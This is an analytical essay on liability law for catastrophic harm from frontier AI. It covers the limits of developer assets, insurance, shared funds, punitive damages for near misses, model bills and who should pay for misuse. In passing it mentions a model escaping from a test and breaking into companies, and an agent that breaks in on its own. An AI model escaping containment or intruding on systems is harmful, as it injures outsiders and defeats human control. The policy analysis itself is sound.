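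Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because regulators have to examine careful companies as well as careless ones, while courts act only after harm. This advantage is small in frontier AI because there are few developers to supervise. Lawsuits are also expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that victims in American injury cases receive only about half of what defendants pay. Under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries, they receive about 85 percent.

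Shavell thought that regulation and liability often work best together. His criteria for choosing between them support regulation as the main protection against catastrophic AI harm, with lawsuits to address carelessness that the regulator missed.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $50 billion in assets. The developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is much smaller than society's:

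expected harm to society = 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

expected loss to the developer = 1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

Liability therefore gives the developer reason to spend only one-twentieth of the risk's cost to society on removing it. If victims would win only half their cases, the share falls to one-fortieth.

Suppose also that a safeguard costs $200 million a year and would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would save society an expected $500 million a year but reduce the developer's expected loss by only $25 million, so a developer that thought only about money would leave it out. Such a developer would buy the safeguard only if it stood to lose at least $400 billion from the catastrophe.

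Changing from negligence to strict liability would not solve this, because strict liability makes the developer more likely to lose the case without giving it more money to pay damages. A company worth $2 trillion would have a reason to buy the safeguard, while a start-up with $1 billion would have almost none. The large company might then move its riskiest work into a small subsidiary, unless the law also made the parent liable.

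### Compulsory insurance

States require drivers to carry insurance partly because many drivers couldn't pay for a serious crash, and a legislature could require the same of AI developers. If an insurer covered the first $100 billion of harm from the model in the example, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. Halving the risk should save the developer $50 million in premiums and another $25 million in expected losses from its own assets. That $75 million is three times what it would save without insurance, but still well short of the safeguard's $200 million cost.

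A safeguard lowers a developer's premium only if the insurer notices it. Car insurers can set prices from millions of past crashes, but AI insurers have no record of catastrophes. If they charged every developer the same, compulsory insurance could make developers less careful, because someone else would pay for the harm. To price each developer's risk, insurers would need access to models and test results, and staff who could judge them. They would in effect become another group of private verifiers, but with their own money at risk.

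A policy large enough to justify the safeguard may not exist at any price. The insurance broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. A single $400 billion policy would put more than half of that at risk, and reinsurers also need their capital to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Insurers can also withdraw from a market when liability becomes unpredictable. According to Ball, this happened in the United States in the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment couldn't afford insurance or couldn't get it at all. An insurance requirement would have stopped those companies from operating.

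### A shared fund

The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current version, each large reactor carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor into a common fund. With roughly 95 reactors, this provides around $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining harm.

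The fund would not cover the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion at the time.

For AI, the design of the fund would matter as much as its size. Suppose five developers each promise $20 billion, and the law limits each developer's liability to that amount, as Price-Anderson does for reactor operators. Victims could collect up to $100 billion, twice what the developer in the example could pay alone. But that developer would stand to lose $20 billion instead of $50 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful.

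A better fund would pay only after the developer at fault had used up its own assets. The fund would then not weaken that developer's incentive to be careful, and the other four developers would each have $20 billion at stake in its safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, American reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and AI developers might do something similar. But Ball points out that competition law makes companies wary of sharing information directly, so an independent body might have to do the inspecting.

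### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could make a developer pay before a catastrophe if it would be unable to pay afterward. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024). When a model does limited harm in a way that shows it could have done far more, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI likewise calls for consequences for limited harms "that suggest that catastrophic harm was reasonably likely".

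In the running example, the developer could pay $50 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves $950 billion uncovered. If there are 1,000 harmful near misses for every catastrophe, each should cost the developer an extra $950 million:

$950 billion ÷ 1,000 = $950 million

A developer with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe would have about one such near miss a year. It would then expect to pay $950 million for near misses and $50 million for the catastrophe. That total equals the full $1 billion of expected harm, so the developer would buy the $200 million safeguard.

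This works only if there are many near misses. If there were only 10 for every catastrophe, the damages for each near miss should be $95 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. A jury would also have to guess how close the model came to causing a catastrophe. If a near miss hurt nobody, there would usually be no one who could sue.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages will seldom be lawful if they are ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $950 million would be 95 times as large. In 2007 the Court also held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. A state could avoid some of these limits by charging developers a fee for each near miss and putting the money in a public fund, but it would need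 to set the fees in advance. The fees would also give developers much more reason to hide near misses, so they should be far higher for those that developers fail to report.

### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute offered state legislatures two ways to strengthen liability. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether it is. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

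Deaths and injuries could be added up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, so the deaths caused by ten unconnected poisoners who killed ten people each would meet the threshold, which they would not under California's SB 53. Oddly, though, families would be excused from proving carelessness only if there were at least 100 victims, and would have to use ordinary law if there were 99.

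The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no such threshold, because it also covers ordinary harm. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, but a victim still has to prove a defect. Courts would consider whether people could stop the model in practice, how well it resisted misuse, and how thoroughly and independently the developer had tested it. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could assume that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's concern, since a developer could not protect itself by failing to test.

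The ARCH Act is better for victims who can't see inside a developer's laboratory, and it would cover a model that escaped before release. But it applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it has the same gap as SB 53. The product bill covers anyone who develops or controls a sufficiently capable and dangerous model, however much compute was used to train it.

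Neither bill requires insurance, which is their main weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the ARCH Act, describes possible failures as too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. If so, the developer couldn't absorb them either, and it would owe victims more than it could pay. Both bills do extend liability to companies that share day-to-day managerial control with the developer, which would make it harder to avoid liability by placing the risk in a subsidiary.

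### Ball's proposal to shield developers

Ball would instead reduce liability for misuse. Developers could choose yearly audits by a licensed private verifier, and in return victims could not sue them over harm that other people did with their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the verifier withdrew its certificate. If the government revoked the verifier's licence, all its clients would lose protection, which would give each a reason to avoid a lax auditor.

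Ball's proposed liability shield does not protect a developer whose own model escapes from a test and harms outsiders, so it would not have covered the break-ins of 2026. Ball thinks such a developer should probably be liable.

| Proposal | What the victim must prove against the developer | If a criminal misused the model |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | The model caused catastrophic harm | The developer is still liable |
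| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | The model was defective and caused the harm | Weak safeguards can count as a defect |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The model took an unintended action that harmed a third party | Unclear |
| Ball's proposal | For misuse, recklessness, deceit or gross negligence if the developer is certified | The developer is usually protected |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule better fits an agent that breaks into a company on its own than a model that does what a terrorist asks. In its announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office mentions civil penalties but doesn't explain how victims could sue.

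Ball's shield would encourage developers to accept audits before Congress requires them, and it would give them more certainty. But a developer that passed its yearly audit and then became careless, though not grossly careless, would not be liable if a criminal used its model to kill people. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which she introduced in 2025, would require less of developers. It would give them a conditional shield for disclosing information about their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

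Medical-device law suggests a compromise. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state product claims over high-risk devices that the FDA had fully reviewed and approved. *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, in The Regulatory Review, explains that Sharkey would let such a suit proceed if it presented evidence of a risk the FDA had not considered. An AI law could similarly protect a certified developer only against claims about risks that its auditor had examined, which would give developers a reason to be fully open with their auditors.

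### Who should pay for a malicious user

The bills disagree about misuse because it is hard to decide who should be liable for it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that makers should usually pay. If millions of people use a product, some will misuse it despite the instructions, and only the maker can change the design for everyone. When American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, employers put guards on their machines, even though workers had often been careless. In Wentworth's view, a product worth more than the harm it does will stay on the market, because its maker can raise the price to cover the cost of liability.

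He would apply this even to deliberate crimes. The criminal would pay first, and the maker would pay whatever the criminal couldn't. If the maker can neither pay for the harm its customers might do nor find an insurer to cover it, he considers the product too dangerous to sell.

Critics reply that malice differs from carelessness. A designer can stop pilots from confusing two levers by changing the shape of one, and the fix keeps working. A criminal, however, looks for a way around each safeguard, so the maker has to anticipate every method. Refraining from murder is no burden to an honest user, but safeguards against murderers can make a product worse for everyone. Sometimes a third party can also prevent the harm more easily than the maker, as when a company that sells synthetic DNA checks its orders.

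Makers also receive only part of the benefit from their products. Suppose a model is worth $50 billion a year to its users and earns its developer $5 billion, while criminals use it to do $10 billion of harm. Society is $40 billion better off with the model, but if the developer has to pay for all the harm and can't raise its prices enough, it will withdraw the model. The Institute for Law & AI's commentary answers this objection by pointing out that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but as the example shows, even that can lead a developer to withdraw a model that does more good than harm.

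Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones. Nobody can sue the telephone company over a caller's fraud. He thinks a developer liable for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence would be liable for almost anything people do. He also expects victims to sue the richest company involved instead of the one most at fault.

The comparison with a power company is weaker when the model runs on the developer's own computers. A power company can't tell what its customers use electricity for, but an AI developer can read a request for help with a pathogen and refuse it, and would lose few honest customers by doing so. The people at risk can do little to protect themselves, and the attacker could never pay the damages. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for mass-casualty weapons. The critics' argument is stronger for ordinary fraud and forgery, where the harm is smaller and safeguards would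 annoy many honest users. The ARCH Act roughly follows this distinction by limiting strict liability for misuse to catastrophic harm.

Under current American law, whether an AI developer is liable when a criminal uses its system to cause a catastrophe may depend on the state. Courts often excuse a company if a third party's crime was unforeseeable, but AI developers have publicly warned about such crimes in their safety frameworks. Some courts have still protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society, and courts could do the same for AI developers.

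Wentworth's rule about uninsurable products would give insurers a veto over new models. They might use it well, but they might also refuse to cover a model simply because they had no data about it. In the 1980s, some vaccine makers lost their insurance even though their products saved many lives. Congress responded in 1986 with a public compensation programme, funded by a tax on each dose. An insurer's refusal is a better reason for a regulator to examine a model than to ban it automatically.

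Open-weight developers would have the most trouble finding insurance, because they can't monitor users or close their accounts, and many charge nothing for the model. The ARCH Act makes them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. A developer could still release a harmless model at little legal risk. But to release a model that might help start an epidemic, the developer would need an insurer willing to cover five years of use by strangers, or enough money to pay the victims itself.
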